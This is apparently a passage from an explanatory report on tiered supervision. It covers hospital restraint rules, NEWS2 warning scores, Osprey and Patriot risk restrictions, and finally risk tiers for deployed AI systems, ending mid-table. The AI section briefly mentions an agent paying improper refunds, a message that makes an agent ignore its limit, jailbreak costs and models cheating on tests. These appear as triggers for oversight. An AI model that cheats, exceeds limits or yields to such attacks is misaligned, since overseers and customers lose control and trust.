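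The authority to restrain a patient ends if nobody renews the order, whereas a missed appointment on a unit watch leaves the restrictions in place. The restraint rule prioritizes preventing unnecessary restraint over the danger of ending it too soon, and a busy doctor cannot prolong restraint simply by failing to respond. If the patient is still violent when the order is about to expire, staff have to reach a practitioner in time, which is presumably one reason renewals do not require a visit.

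The government made a similar compromise over the first evaluation. *Seclusion and Restraint*, a federal notice about the final 2006 rule, reports that the rule strengthened training and expanded the group of practitioners who may evaluate patients. With more people qualified, a ward is more likely to meet the one-hour deadline at night. A nurse who evaluates a patient must then consult the responsible physician or practitioner as soon as possible.

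Hospitals must also report deaths during restraint or seclusion, or within 24 hours afterward, to CMS by the end of the next business day. The same deadline applies to deaths within a week if the restraint or seclusion may reasonably have contributed. If staff used only soft wrist restraints, the hospital instead records deaths during restraint or within the next 24 hours in an internal log. These reports help regulators find the worst outcomes, but they don't cover patients who survived hours of needless restraint.

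Hospitals often break the rules on restraint and seclusion. In training slides on inspections, the hospital association THA (2022) listed 3,704 deficiencies for restraint and seclusion, more than for any other group of patients' rights rules, followed by 2,292 for care in a safe setting. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because restraint and seclusion covers about 60 numbered items on which an inspector can fault a hospital, while care in a safe setting is one item. The restraint and seclusion total also mixes expired orders with missing paperwork and gaps in training.

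A count of violations cannot show whether time limits make restraint shorter or safer. Researchers would need to know how long restraint lasted before and after the limits took effect. Even then, the effect of the limits would be hard to isolate, because the federal rules also introduced examinations, training and reporting. The case for expiring orders rests mainly on the argument that someone should have to keep justifying a dangerous restriction.

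### How NEWS2 turns vital signs into a level of monitoring

On a general ward, the danger is that a patient gets worse and nobody reacts in time. The Royal College of Physicians introduced the National Early Warning Score in 2012 and revised it as NEWS2 in 2017. NHS England requires acute hospitals and ambulance services to use NEWS2.

Nurses take six measurements and note whether the patient is receiving extra oxygen. Each item adds 0 to 3 points, depending on how far it is from normal, for a total of 0 to 20. The table applies the scale in the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017) to an invented patient with a chest infection. The points are in brackets.

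| Measurement | 8 a.m. | 2 p.m. | 3 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 18 (0) | 22 (2) | 23 (2) |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% (1) | 94% (1) | 94% (1) |
| Air or extra oxygen | Air (0) | Air (0) | Oxygen (2) |
| Systolic blood pressure | 124 (0) | 112 (0) | 106 (1) |
| Pulse | 84 (0) | 98 (1) | 114 (2) |
| Consciousness | Alert (0) | Alert (0) | Alert (0) |
| Temperature, °C | 37.6 (0) | 38.4 (1) | 38.6 (1) |
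| **Total** | **1** | **5** | **9** |

No single reading is extreme enough to score 3 points. Her oxygen saturation at 3 p.m. is the same as an hour earlier, but she now needs extra oxygen to maintain it. The total rises because several things are getting slightly worse at once, which a nurse looking at each number separately might miss.

The total then determines the response. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) specifies both how often nurses must check the patient and who must become involved:

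| Score | Minimum frequency of checks | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Ward staff continue routine monitoring |
| 1 to 4 | Every 4 to 6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to check more often or escalate |
| 3 for any single measurement | Every hour | The nurse informs the medical team, which decides whether to escalate |
| 5 or 6 | Every hour | The nurse immediately informs the medical team and requests an urgent assessment by someone competent in acute illness |
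| 7 or more | Continuously | The nurse immediately informs a senior doctor on the medical team; a team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment |

At 8 a.m., the patient's next check could wait until 2 p.m. At a score of 5, checks were required every hour and a clinician had to be brought in. At a score of 9, an emergency team was required. A junior nurse can apply the rule for changing tiers alone at night, whereas a unit watch begins with a clinician recommending it and a commander deciding on it.

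The Royal College of Physicians later added deadlines in its *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020). Under the guidance, a clinician should assess a patient with a new score of 5 or 6 within 60 minutes, and one with a new score of 7 or more within 30 minutes. If a patient in the higher group does not improve, a senior clinician should review the case within an hour. The guidance recommends checking patients in this group every 30 minutes at first, but it also repeats the earlier advice that continuous monitoring is essential for them. Staff on a ward without enough monitors could therefore treat the 30-minute checks as the minimum required.

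Clinicians can change the trigger for an individual patient. Someone with chronic lung disease may have low oxygen every day, and a score that constantly triggered urgent calls would soon stop being useful. NEWS2 has a second oxygen scale for patients whose lungs cannot clear enough carbon dioxide and whose prescribed saturation is 88% to 92%. A saturation of 90% adds 3 points on the normal scale and none on the second. According to the college, hospitals often use the second scale for patients without the confirmed diagnosis it requires. This mistake can prevent an alarm that should have gone off.

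The guidance also deals with missing information. If staff do not know whether a patient's confusion is new, they should assume that it is, which adds 3 points and triggers an urgent assessment. If the equipment cannot obtain a measurement, they should respond immediately. They should also call for an urgent review whenever they are worried about a patient, whatever the score.

### Emergency teams and the MERIT trial

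A score can help only if the people called in response can do something useful. Many hospitals created medical emergency teams, which go to a deteriorating patient before their heart stops. Early studies suggested that these teams reduced deaths and cardiac arrests, but the studies were small, confined to a single hospital or not randomized.

The MERIT trial, published in 2005, tested the idea on a much larger scale in 23 Australian hospitals. Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006) summarize and criticize the trial in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult than anticipated*. The trial's researchers randomly assigned 12 hospitals to introduce emergency teams and 11 to continue as before. For four months, staff in the first group learned when to call the team, with the criteria printed on cards attached to their ID badges. The researchers then compared the two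 groups over six months.

| Per 1,000 admissions | Hospitals without the new teams | Hospitals with them |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to an emergency team | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Cardiac arrests, unplanned intensive care admissions and unexpected deaths combined | 5.86 | 5.31 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 |
| Unplanned intensive care admissions | 4.68 | 4.19 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 |

Calls almost tripled, but the differences in patient outcomes were small enough to be chance. The combined measure showed a reduction of about 9% (p = 0.64). The trial was also too small. Its designers had calculated that 18 hospitals would probably be enough to detect a 30% reduction, but bad outcomes were rarer than expected and hospitals differed more from one another, so the trial would have needed more than 100 hospitals.

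The hospitals may also have used the new teams too little. Among patients who met the calling criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell in both groups during the trial. Hospitals in the comparison group may have read about emergency teams, or their existing cardiac arrest teams may already have been doing similar work. Chrysochoou and Gunn still favored the new teams, partly because colleagues at their hospital in Pittsburgh agreed that such teams saved lives. This is weak evidence, since doctors remember the patients a team rescued and cannot see what would have happened without it.

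A later analysis of the same data, *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events*, found fewer serious adverse events where a larger share of emergency calls came early, meaning that they did not involve a cardiac arrest or death. But this pattern could appear even if calling early made no difference, because the two measures are connected by definition. If a hospital has fewer cardiac arrests for any reason, fewer of its calls are for cardiac arrests, and the share of early calls goes up.

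Reviews of the wider literature have not found a large benefit. SUPPORT Summaries' *Do rapid-response systems improve clinical outcomes?* (2017) concluded that these systems may slightly reduce deaths and cardiac arrests among adults. Cochrane's 2021 review, *Checklists and specialist teams to recognise and manage sick people in hospital*, covered four randomized trials with 455,226 participants and found that warning scores combined with response teams may make little or no difference to deaths, intensive care admissions or cardiac arrests. Its firmest result comes from a single trial that combined the same kinds of outcome as MERIT and found an odds ratio of 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.16), which is consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm.

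### Late checks and missed calls

One possible reason for these disappointing results is that staff do not follow the protocol. *Effect of Digital Early Warning Scores on Hospital Vital Sign Observation Protocol Adherence* (Wong, Bonnici and colleagues, 2024) measured adherence in the four hospitals of Oxford University Hospitals, an NHS trust that replaced paper charts with tablets in 2015 and 2016. The hospitals used an older score than NEWS2. After a score of 3 or more, the protocol required another set of observations within an hour and a review by a senior doctor.

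The median time to the next observation was 128 minutes with paper charts and 131 minutes with the tablets, which calculated the score automatically and displayed the protocol's advice. Staff found the tablets easy to use. In both groups, a quarter of rechecks happened within about 73 minutes, which suggests that more than three-quarters missed the one-hour deadline.

The wards were not randomly assigned, and the study had far less data on paper charts (1,084 admissions) than on tablets (11,718). Even so, it is unlikely to have missed a large effect of the tablets. Arithmetic errors and forgotten rules apparently did not cause the delays in checks. The nurses may have had too many patients, or may have judged that some patients with a score of 3 were in no danger. If many of these judgments were right, the trigger was too sensitive for the staff available. The times of the checks alone do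 not show whether nurses neglected patients or prioritized sensibly.

*Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems in Managing Deteriorating Patients* (Difonzo, 2019) reviewed 31 studies of how ward staff monitor patients and call for help. Staff repeatedly failed to record vital signs, which can leave no score to act on. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores … improve patient outcomes* (Scott, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) cites other research that found staff hesitate to escalate because of fear, low confidence and a hierarchical culture. A junior nurse who calls a senior doctor at 3 a.m. over a false alarm may be slower to call the next time.

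Under Martha's rule, which NHS acute hospitals in England are due to adopt fully during 2026/27, staff, patients and families can ask a different team for a review if they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding. Staff must also ask patients at least daily how they feel. SIGN's *3-year scoping report* (2026), from Scotland's clinical guideline body, summarizes the research on calls by families, five before-and-after studies that give only weak evidence of a benefit. In three of the studies, calls from staff led to a transfer to more intensive care more often than calls from families did. Some extra false alarms may be acceptable in order to catch patients whose own team is not responding.

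### Detecting deterioration and preventing harm

The evidence that warning scores can identify patients at risk is much stronger than the evidence that using them saves lives. Scott and colleagues note that many studies have tested the accuracy of NEWS and NEWS2, and most find the scores useful for detecting deterioration, at least in the short term.

A useful warning score can still raise many false alarms. SIGN's report includes a study by Piedmont and colleagues of ambulance patients, 1.6% of whom had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. NEWS2 flagged 73.1% of the patients with sepsis and correctly did not flag 81.6% of the others. Among 10,000 such patients, 160 would have sepsis. The score would flag about 117 of them and miss 43, but it would also flag about 1,810 patients without sepsis. Only about 6% of the flagged patients would have sepsis. Many of the rest may have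 been seriously ill with something else, which NEWS2 is also supposed to detect, but a clinician would still have to assess all of them.

Nurses often notice trouble that the vital signs do not show. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (2026) compared models that predict cardiac arrest or death 12 hours ahead. It rated them by F-measure, a 0-to-1 score that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of events the model catches. A model based on clinical data scored 0.16. One based on patterns in nurses' record-keeping, which reflect their concern about a patient, scored 0.19, and a model using both scored 0.25. All of these scores are low, but they support the college's instruction to act on a nurse's worry even when the patient's score is normal.

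A trial in a US hospital gives the most direct evidence that good detection may not be enough. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of digital tools, describes how Bailey and colleagues tested a warning system on 19,116 patients. Its alerts were highly specific, so the patients it flagged were at increased risk of intensive care or death. Yet flagged patients whose alerts were sent to the nurse manager in real time were just as likely to die or go to intensive care as flagged patients in the comparison group.

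More frequent measurement has not clearly helped either. SIGN cites a 2024 guideline that pooled randomized trials of continuous and intermittent monitoring outside intensive care. The relative risk of death was 0.94, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 1.38, so the true effect could be a large benefit or a large harm. The guideline made no recommendation for or against routine continuous monitoring.

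Scott and colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether NEWS or NEWS2 improves outcomes. Across 11 studies, the odds of dying were 21% lower with the score (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.94). The apparent benefit came from studies that compared a hospital before and after it introduced the score, without a control group. Many of these compared different times of year, when hospitals may treat different illnesses. The one randomized trial and the two controlled comparisons found no difference in deaths. When the reviewers removed results available only as conference abstracts, the odds ratio rose to 0.91 and the confidence interval included 1 (no effect).

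By far the largest study in the review, with about 13 million patients in the UK, found nearly identical mortality in hospitals with and without NEWS. The hospitals without NEWS used other warning scores, so the study suggests that the choice of score matters little, but it doesn't show whether using a score is better than using none.

Some findings are more hopeful. Scott and colleagues found a larger reduction in deaths where hospitals introduced NEWS as part of a package, often with a standard procedure for calling a response team. This fits the idea that the response matters more than the score, though most of these studies were also weak. The 2026 paper on nurses' concern also mentions a recent trial in which a system based on nurses' records had positive outcomes.

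Stronger evidence comes from a trial by Todd and colleagues, also summarized by SIGN, in 20 emergency departments in England and Wales. The researchers randomly assigned 7,667 patients with suspected sepsis to either usual care based on NEWS2 or the same care plus a rapid blood test for procalcitonin, a marker of bacterial infection, with advice on how to use the result. After 28 days, 13.6% of patients in the test group had died, compared with 16.6% of the others. The researchers could not explain the difference. The trial shows that changing what clinicians know and do after a warning can affect survival, but not whether NEWS2 itself helps, because both groups had it.

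No study in the review by Scott and colleagues found that NEWS or NEWS2 made outcomes worse, and they support continued use of the score. They add that it may be too late for a randomized trial of NEWS2 against no score in many settings, because so many hospitals and ambulance services already use it.

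## How do armed forces keep risky weapons and software in service under restriction?

Armed forces often keep using a weapon after they find a dangerous fault in it, because a repair may take years and they may have no replacement. Restrictions on equipment can last much longer than restrictions on people, because a soldier on unit watch may recover within days, but a flawed gear stays flawed until someone replaces it. The US military has a standard method for grading hazards and deciding who may accept them. Its experience with the V-22 Osprey aircraft shows how easily a known hazard can go unresolved for years. The Patriot missile system shows that a restriction can itself contribute to an accident.

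### Grading a hazard and accepting the risk

*MIL-STD-882E*, the US Defense Department's standard for system safety, covers hardware and software from design to disposal. AcqNotes, a reference site on military purchasing, dates the latest change to September 2023. Under the standard, engineers should eliminate a hazard where possible. Otherwise they reduce the risk, and an official must formally accept what remains.

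Engineers first give the hazard a severity from 1 to 4 and a probability from A to E. Together these make a code such as 1D, which the Navy writes as I-D. The standard's table turns the code into one of four risk levels:

| Severity | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Critical (2) | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
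| Marginal (3) | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Negligible (4) | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

A sixth category, F, is for hazards that engineers have eliminated. A catastrophic hazard, such as one that could kill someone or destroy an aircraft, is always rated at least Medium unless engineers eliminate it.

Since 2007, the department has required an official to accept a risk before anyone exposes people or equipment to it. The standard leaves the choice of official to a separate instruction, DoDI 5000.02, according to Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 › System Safety*. Higher risks need a more senior official. A representative of the system's users must also formally agree before the official accepts a Serious or High risk, according to the text reproduced by AcqNotes. If accidents or user feedback later show that a risk is higher or lower than people thought, an official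 must accept the revised risk. This requirement does not oblige anyone to review a risk again unless new data arrive.

One of the Osprey's hazards shows how the grading works. The Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an airplane. Some of its transmission gears contain inclusions, impurities in the steel where a crack can start. A broken gear can bring down the aircraft, so the severity is catastrophic (I). The Navy expects this to happen at least once per million flight hours, so the probability is remote (D). The resulting code, I-D, is a Serious risk in the table.

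The manufacturer can reduce the number of inclusions by melting the steel three times instead of two. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reviewed a risk assessment from December 2024, which estimated that this would cut the risk of such failures by 85%. Even then, the expected rate of catastrophic failures would not fall below one per million flight hours. If 15% of the original rate is still at least one per million, the original rate must be at least

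1 / 0.15 ≈ 6.7 per million flight hours.

The new steel could therefore prevent about six out of seven of these accidents without changing the code or the risk level. An official who saw only the risk level could not tell that the hazard had become much smaller, or notice if it had grown several times larger within the same band.

The table also grades each hazard separately. The Osprey has 12 unresolved hazards with the code I-D. If they are independent and each causes just one catastrophe per million flight hours, together they cause 12 per million hours, or about one every 83,000 hours. Each hazard would still be rated Serious. Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which manages the Osprey program for the Navy, acknowledged in a 2025 review that it did not regularly reassess an aircraft's airworthiness to account for accumulated risk.

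### The Osprey's return to flight

On November 29, 2023, an Air Force Osprey crashed off the Japanese island of Yakushima, killing all eight people on board. The Congressional Research Service's *V-22 Osprey Aircraft* (2025) summarizes the accident board's findings. The pilot received a series of warnings of metal chips in the gearbox oil and disregarded some of them. He diverted to an airport only after a warning to land as soon as possible, and the left gearbox failed on the final approach. The board blamed the crash on the gearbox failure but also faulted the pilot for not landing sooner.

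The pilot was missing important information. The program office had not told the units about its earlier assessments of gearbox risks, which limited the services' opportunity to change their guidance and training. This finding comes from *Osprey Aircraft* (Moldafsky, 2026), testimony to Congress on an investigation by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The Air Current reported that NAVAIR had known about the danger from inclusions for more than a decade. A user representative may agree to a risk, as the standard requires, without the crews hearing of it.

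NAVAIR grounded the entire Osprey fleet on December 6, 2023, and lifted the grounding in March 2024. According to CBS News, NAVAIR added maintenance inspections and new limits on how crews could fly the aircraft. The best-known limit required an Osprey to stay within 30 minutes of a suitable airfield, or about 128 nautical miles at its maximum cruising speed of 255 knots. The Navy bought its version to carry cargo to aircraft carriers over distances of up to 1,150 nautical miles, so the limit ruled out much of that work. The Navy kept its aging C-2 cargo planes in service to fill the gap.

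The distance limit makes sense for a gearbox that gives warning before it fails, if the crew acts on the warning. It would help less against a hard clutch engagement, the fault that killed five Marines in California in June 2022. The clutch slips and then grips again, sending a sudden surge of power through the drive system. The crew had reported overheating gearboxes and received permission to move to a position where the gearboxes could cool, but the aircraft hit the ground within two minutes.

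To address the clutch problem, NAVAIR ordered units in 2023 to replace the input quills, the assemblies that connect the engine to the gearbox, at 800 flight hours. The clutch events had occurred in aircraft whose quills had flown longer than that, and both quills on the aircraft that crashed had flown more than 2,000 hours. NAVAIR had first observed the problem in 2010 and graded it I-D, so it took 13 years to put an effective limit in place. The pattern may have been hard to see at first, because the number of events rose sharply only in 2022.

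In November 2024, another Osprey gear broke because of an inclusion, but the crew landed safely. NAVAIR briefly stopped flights again and found that most such failures happened early in a gear's life. NAVAIR (2024) then ordered units to check the flight hours on every gearbox. Aircraft whose gearboxes had passed a set number of hours could return to flying under the March restrictions. The others had to fly under additional controls until their gearboxes passed that number or were replaced with upgraded ones.

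NAVAIR's graded supervision was fairly precise. It had two tiers, used evidence about the fault to assign aircraft to them, and defined in advance how an aircraft could step down to lighter supervision. An aircraft could also step down without repair, because hours of safe flying were evidence that its gears were sound.

The end of the main restrictions has been much less predictable. In June 2024, officials told Congress that full operations would not resume before mid-2025. By April 2025, the Marine Corps expected them to resume in 2026. Defense Daily's *V-22s to Resume Restriction-Free Flight a Year Later Than Initially Projected* (2026) put the return to full operations at December 2027. The Navy kept using the aircraft in the meantime, and three Ospreys left with the carrier *George H.W. Bush* on March 31, 2026 (McDonald, 2026, *CMV-22B Ospreys deploy with Bush despite flight restrictions*).

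Production of the new gearboxes helps explain the delay. Manufacturers were making 12 a month, Defense Daily reported. The three services had 429 Ospreys in June 2025, and each needs two gearboxes. At that rate, replacing them all would take

858 / 12 ≈ 72 months, or six years.

Deliveries of parts made with the new steel were due to begin in January 2026, so the work would continue into 2032. Shephard's *USMC advances MV-22B Osprey safety and reliability upgrades* gives January 2033 as the completion date for the Marine Corps fleet, which fits this estimate. By the end of 2027, the factories would have made enough parts for only about a third of the aircraft. Unless production speeds up, the services will have to either keep some Ospreys under restriction after that date or lift the limits on aircraft with the older gears.

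### How long the risks stayed open, and who was tracking them

GAO and NAVAIR both published reviews of the Osprey on December 12, 2025. GAO examined 79 risk assessments the program office had identified since 2010. By June 2025, the office had closed 45. Another 19 were open, meaning nobody had yet completed an analysis or responded with a repair or a change of procedure. The office was monitoring the remaining 15 for trends. Six of those 15 concerned general dangers of military flying, such as bird strikes, and the office had accepted them for the life of the program.

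Excluding the six general dangers, 28 assessments remained unresolved, with a median age of about nine years. Seventeen had been unresolved for six to 14 years. NAVAIR counted 28 unresolved catastrophic risks, which matches GAO's figure only by coincidence because the two used different definitions. The average age of NAVAIR's 28 risks was more than ten years, the highest for any Navy aircraft, according to Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025).

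Some of the unresolved risks on NAVAIR's list already had controls, and the office kept others open to watch for trends, so an unresolved risk is not always a neglected one. The total can also be misleading. The F-35 fighter has more unresolved catastrophic risks than the Osprey, but only two of them have the code I-D, compared with 12 of the Osprey's.

The Osprey had 12 accidents in the military's most severe class in four years, seven of which involved part failures. NAVAIR found that the program office had already recorded these dangers in its database, and concluded that failure to deal with them in time had led to catastrophic outcomes in five of the 12 accidents. Over the life of the program, six of the 12 hazards coded I-D had led to 74 incidents in flight, three of them catastrophic.

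Part of the problem was that, as Moldafsky testified, the program had not made anyone responsible for periodically reviewing efforts to resolve the risks. Earlier investigations of the Osprey, in 2001, 2009 and 2017, had also ended without a way to track whether anyone carried out their recommendations. If the official who accepted a risk moves to another post, the acceptance remains valid and no successor has to defend it.

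Better tracking would not have solved every problem. Officials described difficult engineering, shifting budgets and trouble taking aircraft out of use for repairs. The three services also had different missions and tolerated different amounts of risk. An annual review held on time might have found the same repair unfunded each year, but a named person would have learned from it that the danger remained and had a reason to restrict the aircraft until the repair was done.

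The list was also too narrow. Units told GAO that heavy workloads, inexperienced maintenance staff and limited flying time for crews were among their main safety concerns. The program office graded hazards in the aircraft and excluded these concerns because the services control training and staffing. Yet human error during operations accounted for 138 of the 242 reported causes of serious Osprey accidents, while equipment failure accounted for 73.

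GAO's accident figures for the Osprey do not yet show whether the flight restrictions work, because they end in September 2024, about six months after the aircraft returned to flight, and include the crashes that led to the restrictions. In fiscal years 2023 and 2024, the combined rate for the two most severe classes of accident was 13.93 per 100,000 flight hours in the Marine Corps, up from 8.58 over the previous eight years, and 88.74 in the Air Force, up from 50.58. The Air Force has only about 50 Ospreys, so one or two accidents change its rate considerably.

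The Osprey's safety record also depends on which accidents are counted. From 2015 to 2024, the Marine Corps Osprey had 2.56 accidents of the most severe class per 100,000 flight hours, slightly fewer than the Marine Corps average of 2.67. The Air Force version had 11.55, seven times the Air Force average. The Air Force flies its Ospreys on special operations missions, often in dust and with rough landings, so the same aircraft may need tighter limits in one service than in another.

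NAVAIR (2025) concluded that the Osprey was airworthy "under established controls" and said the services were carrying out the review's 32 recommendations. The recommendations include annual reviews of all program risks and annual crew briefings on open risks and temporary precautions, both already under way. GAO wanted an oversight structure across all three services that defines who must resolve each risk and who must conduct the reviews. The Defense Department agreed, but all five of GAO's recommendations were still open as of July 2026, according to GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025).

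### The Patriot and the order to get ready

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. The restrictions on it in the 2003 Iraq war concerned an automated decision, so they are closer to the problem of supervising software. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, drew on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working with the system. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

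Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for defending against nuclear missiles. Patriot has to work in much more crowded skies, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to control each step, and crews used the mode against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. In Hawley's view, its apparent success made the Army overconfident. He wrote a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automation in air defense and urged caution, but his warnings had no effect.

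On March 22, 2003, a British Tornado was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery signaled the aircraft to identify itself as friendly and received no answer, according to McCarthy's (2013) timeline in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported US Central Command's conclusion that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" after the Tornado's identification equipment failed. The airmen had checked their equipment during the flight and noted that the switches were set correctly.

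Commanders wanted to keep Patriot's protection against missiles but get a second look before it fired, so they told units to put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, tracking objects and selecting targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Before the restriction, a launcher was normally ready and the operator's task was to stop a mistaken shot. Afterward, making a launcher ready would fire a missile if the system had already selected a target in automatic mode, so crews had to remember that this preparatory step could now be the decision to shoot.

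The second loss happened under this rule. Radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director wanted only to prepare for a possible shot. He either did not know or had forgotten that his batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired at the false track. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

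An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he could have ended the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The order would have been harmless if the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode, or if the control for readying a launcher had warned that it would also fire. The restriction depended on a person at one site, under the pressure of an apparent attack, remembering a setting at another.

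After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, imposed a much stricter rule that barred crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrives, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from the fight. Patriot units fired no more missiles in that phase of the war, but no more Iraqi missiles came either, so the lack of further friendly-fire losses does not show that the rule was a good compromise. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

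The US military had a strong reason to keep Patriot in service. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, found that Patriot units had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board estimated that the 60 or so Patriot units in the area could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Suppose there were 3 million observations and the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million. It would produce three false targets alongside nine real ones, so a quarter of its targets would be friendly. The actual share was similar. *Looking Back at 20 Years of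 MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that two of the 11 US Patriot engagements, or 18%, were attacks on friendly aircraft. An error rate that sounds tiny in a test can therefore be unacceptable when real threats are rare. For the same reason, most patients flagged for sepsis may not have it.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to support it. The board also wanted better identification equipment and better links between air defense systems, because a Patriot battery could be almost isolated on the battlefield. More control would help an isolated crew only if the crew had other evidence it could use to challenge the system.

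Hawley agreed that people should have more influence over the system, but he doubted they could supervise it reliably for long periods. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Operators who rarely intervene lose practice, and a long run without errors makes them less inclined to check. In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully autonomous in practice, whatever its official mode.

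The Army had made this worse before the war by reducing training and putting less experienced soldiers in Patriot crews. Its own investigators criticized the training for teaching fixed drills at the expense of judgment. Afterward, the Army added more oversight of decisions to fire and taught crews to question the system's classification of objects. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened training and still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar errors continued in tests, especially when crews faced situations they had not rehearsed.

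### Software whose permission runs out

The government accepts the risk of running software through an authorization to operate, a senior official's formal decision that the risk of running a computer system is acceptable, usually for a limited time and under stated conditions. Defense contractors had to stop using a system once its authorization ended, so an overdue review immediately took the system away from the people who needed it. By contrast, the Osprey kept flying when a review of one of its hazards was overdue.

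With a three-year limit, the acceptance of a hazard that stayed open for nine years would have come up for renewal about three times. Each time, a named official would have had to accept the danger again or stop the flights. That might have led to an earlier 800-hour limit on clutch parts, which did not require a new design.

An official would find it much harder to let permission lapse for more than 400 aircraft than for one contractor's computer. When stopping is not a real option, everyone knows the official will renew permission, and the review can become a matter of updating the dates on old documents. A missed deadline could tighten the restrictions by one step instead of ending permission, for example by reducing the permitted distance from an airfield. The services could tolerate this for a few weeks, so people would believe that the official would let it take effect.

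Ongoing authorization, which replaces the end date with reviews at a set frequency, can reveal problems sooner, but only if someone reads the monitoring results and has the authority to act on them. The Osprey program had its hazards in a database for years, but recording them was not enough to get the parts replaced.

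## How would a deployed AI system be placed on a tier?

Nurses can use the NEWS2 score to decide how closely to watch a patient, but no comparable score for AI systems has been shown to work on real cases. Several proposals differ in what they rate and which decisions they leave to judgment. Any of them would need triggers for reassessing a system and a rule for turning the findings into a tier.

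### What could trigger elevated-risk status

Six kinds of event or evidence could justify supervising a system more closely. The examples again use the online retailer whose agent pays refunds.

| Trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| Incident | The agent pays 38 refunds for goods that customers kept |
| Failed retest | In a monthly test, a refund above the limit goes through |
| Newly found capability | The provider reports that the model can find flaws in payment software |
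| Broken safeguard | A researcher publishes a message that makes the agent ignore its limit |
| Change of use | The sales department lets the agent approve warranty claims too |
| Missing evidence | The last test of the refund limit predates the current model |

An incident is the clearest trigger, but by then someone has already suffered a loss, so Srivastava also counts near misses. Under R-BED's default settings, one completed harm of a serious kind stops the system pending review, while repeated near misses require a repair. If a safeguard against a serious harm fails a retest, the decision goes to a higher authority, and the system stops if it had no other barrier. Reviewers must also escalate when they receive more alerts than they can read, because nobody is monitoring the unread ones.

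Leading AI developers already use triggers based on capability. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how they work. A developer sets a capability threshold, tests whether a model has reached it, and adds safeguards if the model could otherwise enable serious harm. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the frameworks of five large developers sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority.

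Outsiders often discover broken safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports how much it cost to develop jailbreaks, techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, against four leading models. For the weakest, Grok 4.5, it cost $58 to develop one that extracted harmful information in every area tested. The testers found no such universal jailbreak for the two strongest models and estimated that one would probably cost more than $14,000. A finding like the one about Grok 4.5 is a trigger for every company that uses the model, but each still has to check whether the attack defeats its own safeguards.

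A deployer could also use published test results to trigger a review. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports safety tests of new models, including how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of test runs. A deployer with a 5% limit would have had to review any agent built on that model, though the result would not show how the agent behaves with the deployer's own tools and instructions.

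Missing evidence is the most contentious trigger, because companies may resent restrictions when nothing has visibly gone wrong. In R-BED, a claim that a system is safe in some respect becomes "unresolved" when the evidence for it expires. If the claim concerns a serious harm, the system may then operate only under restrictions, if at all. Without such a rule, a deployer could avoid failing a retest by not retesting.

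### R-BED's five inputs and six rules

R-BED has the most detailed rules for assigning tiers. Srivastava, an independent researcher, published the specification on November 5, 2026. Nobody has tested it in practice, and its thresholds are illustrative defaults; each organization would have to set and justify its own.

The rules apply to a pathway, meaning one way in which a system could cause harm. The same agent can therefore have one pathway on a strict tier and another on a loose one. Reviewers rate each pathway on five inputs:

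| Input | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Consequence class | 1 (low) to 4 (severe), ignoring any safeguards |
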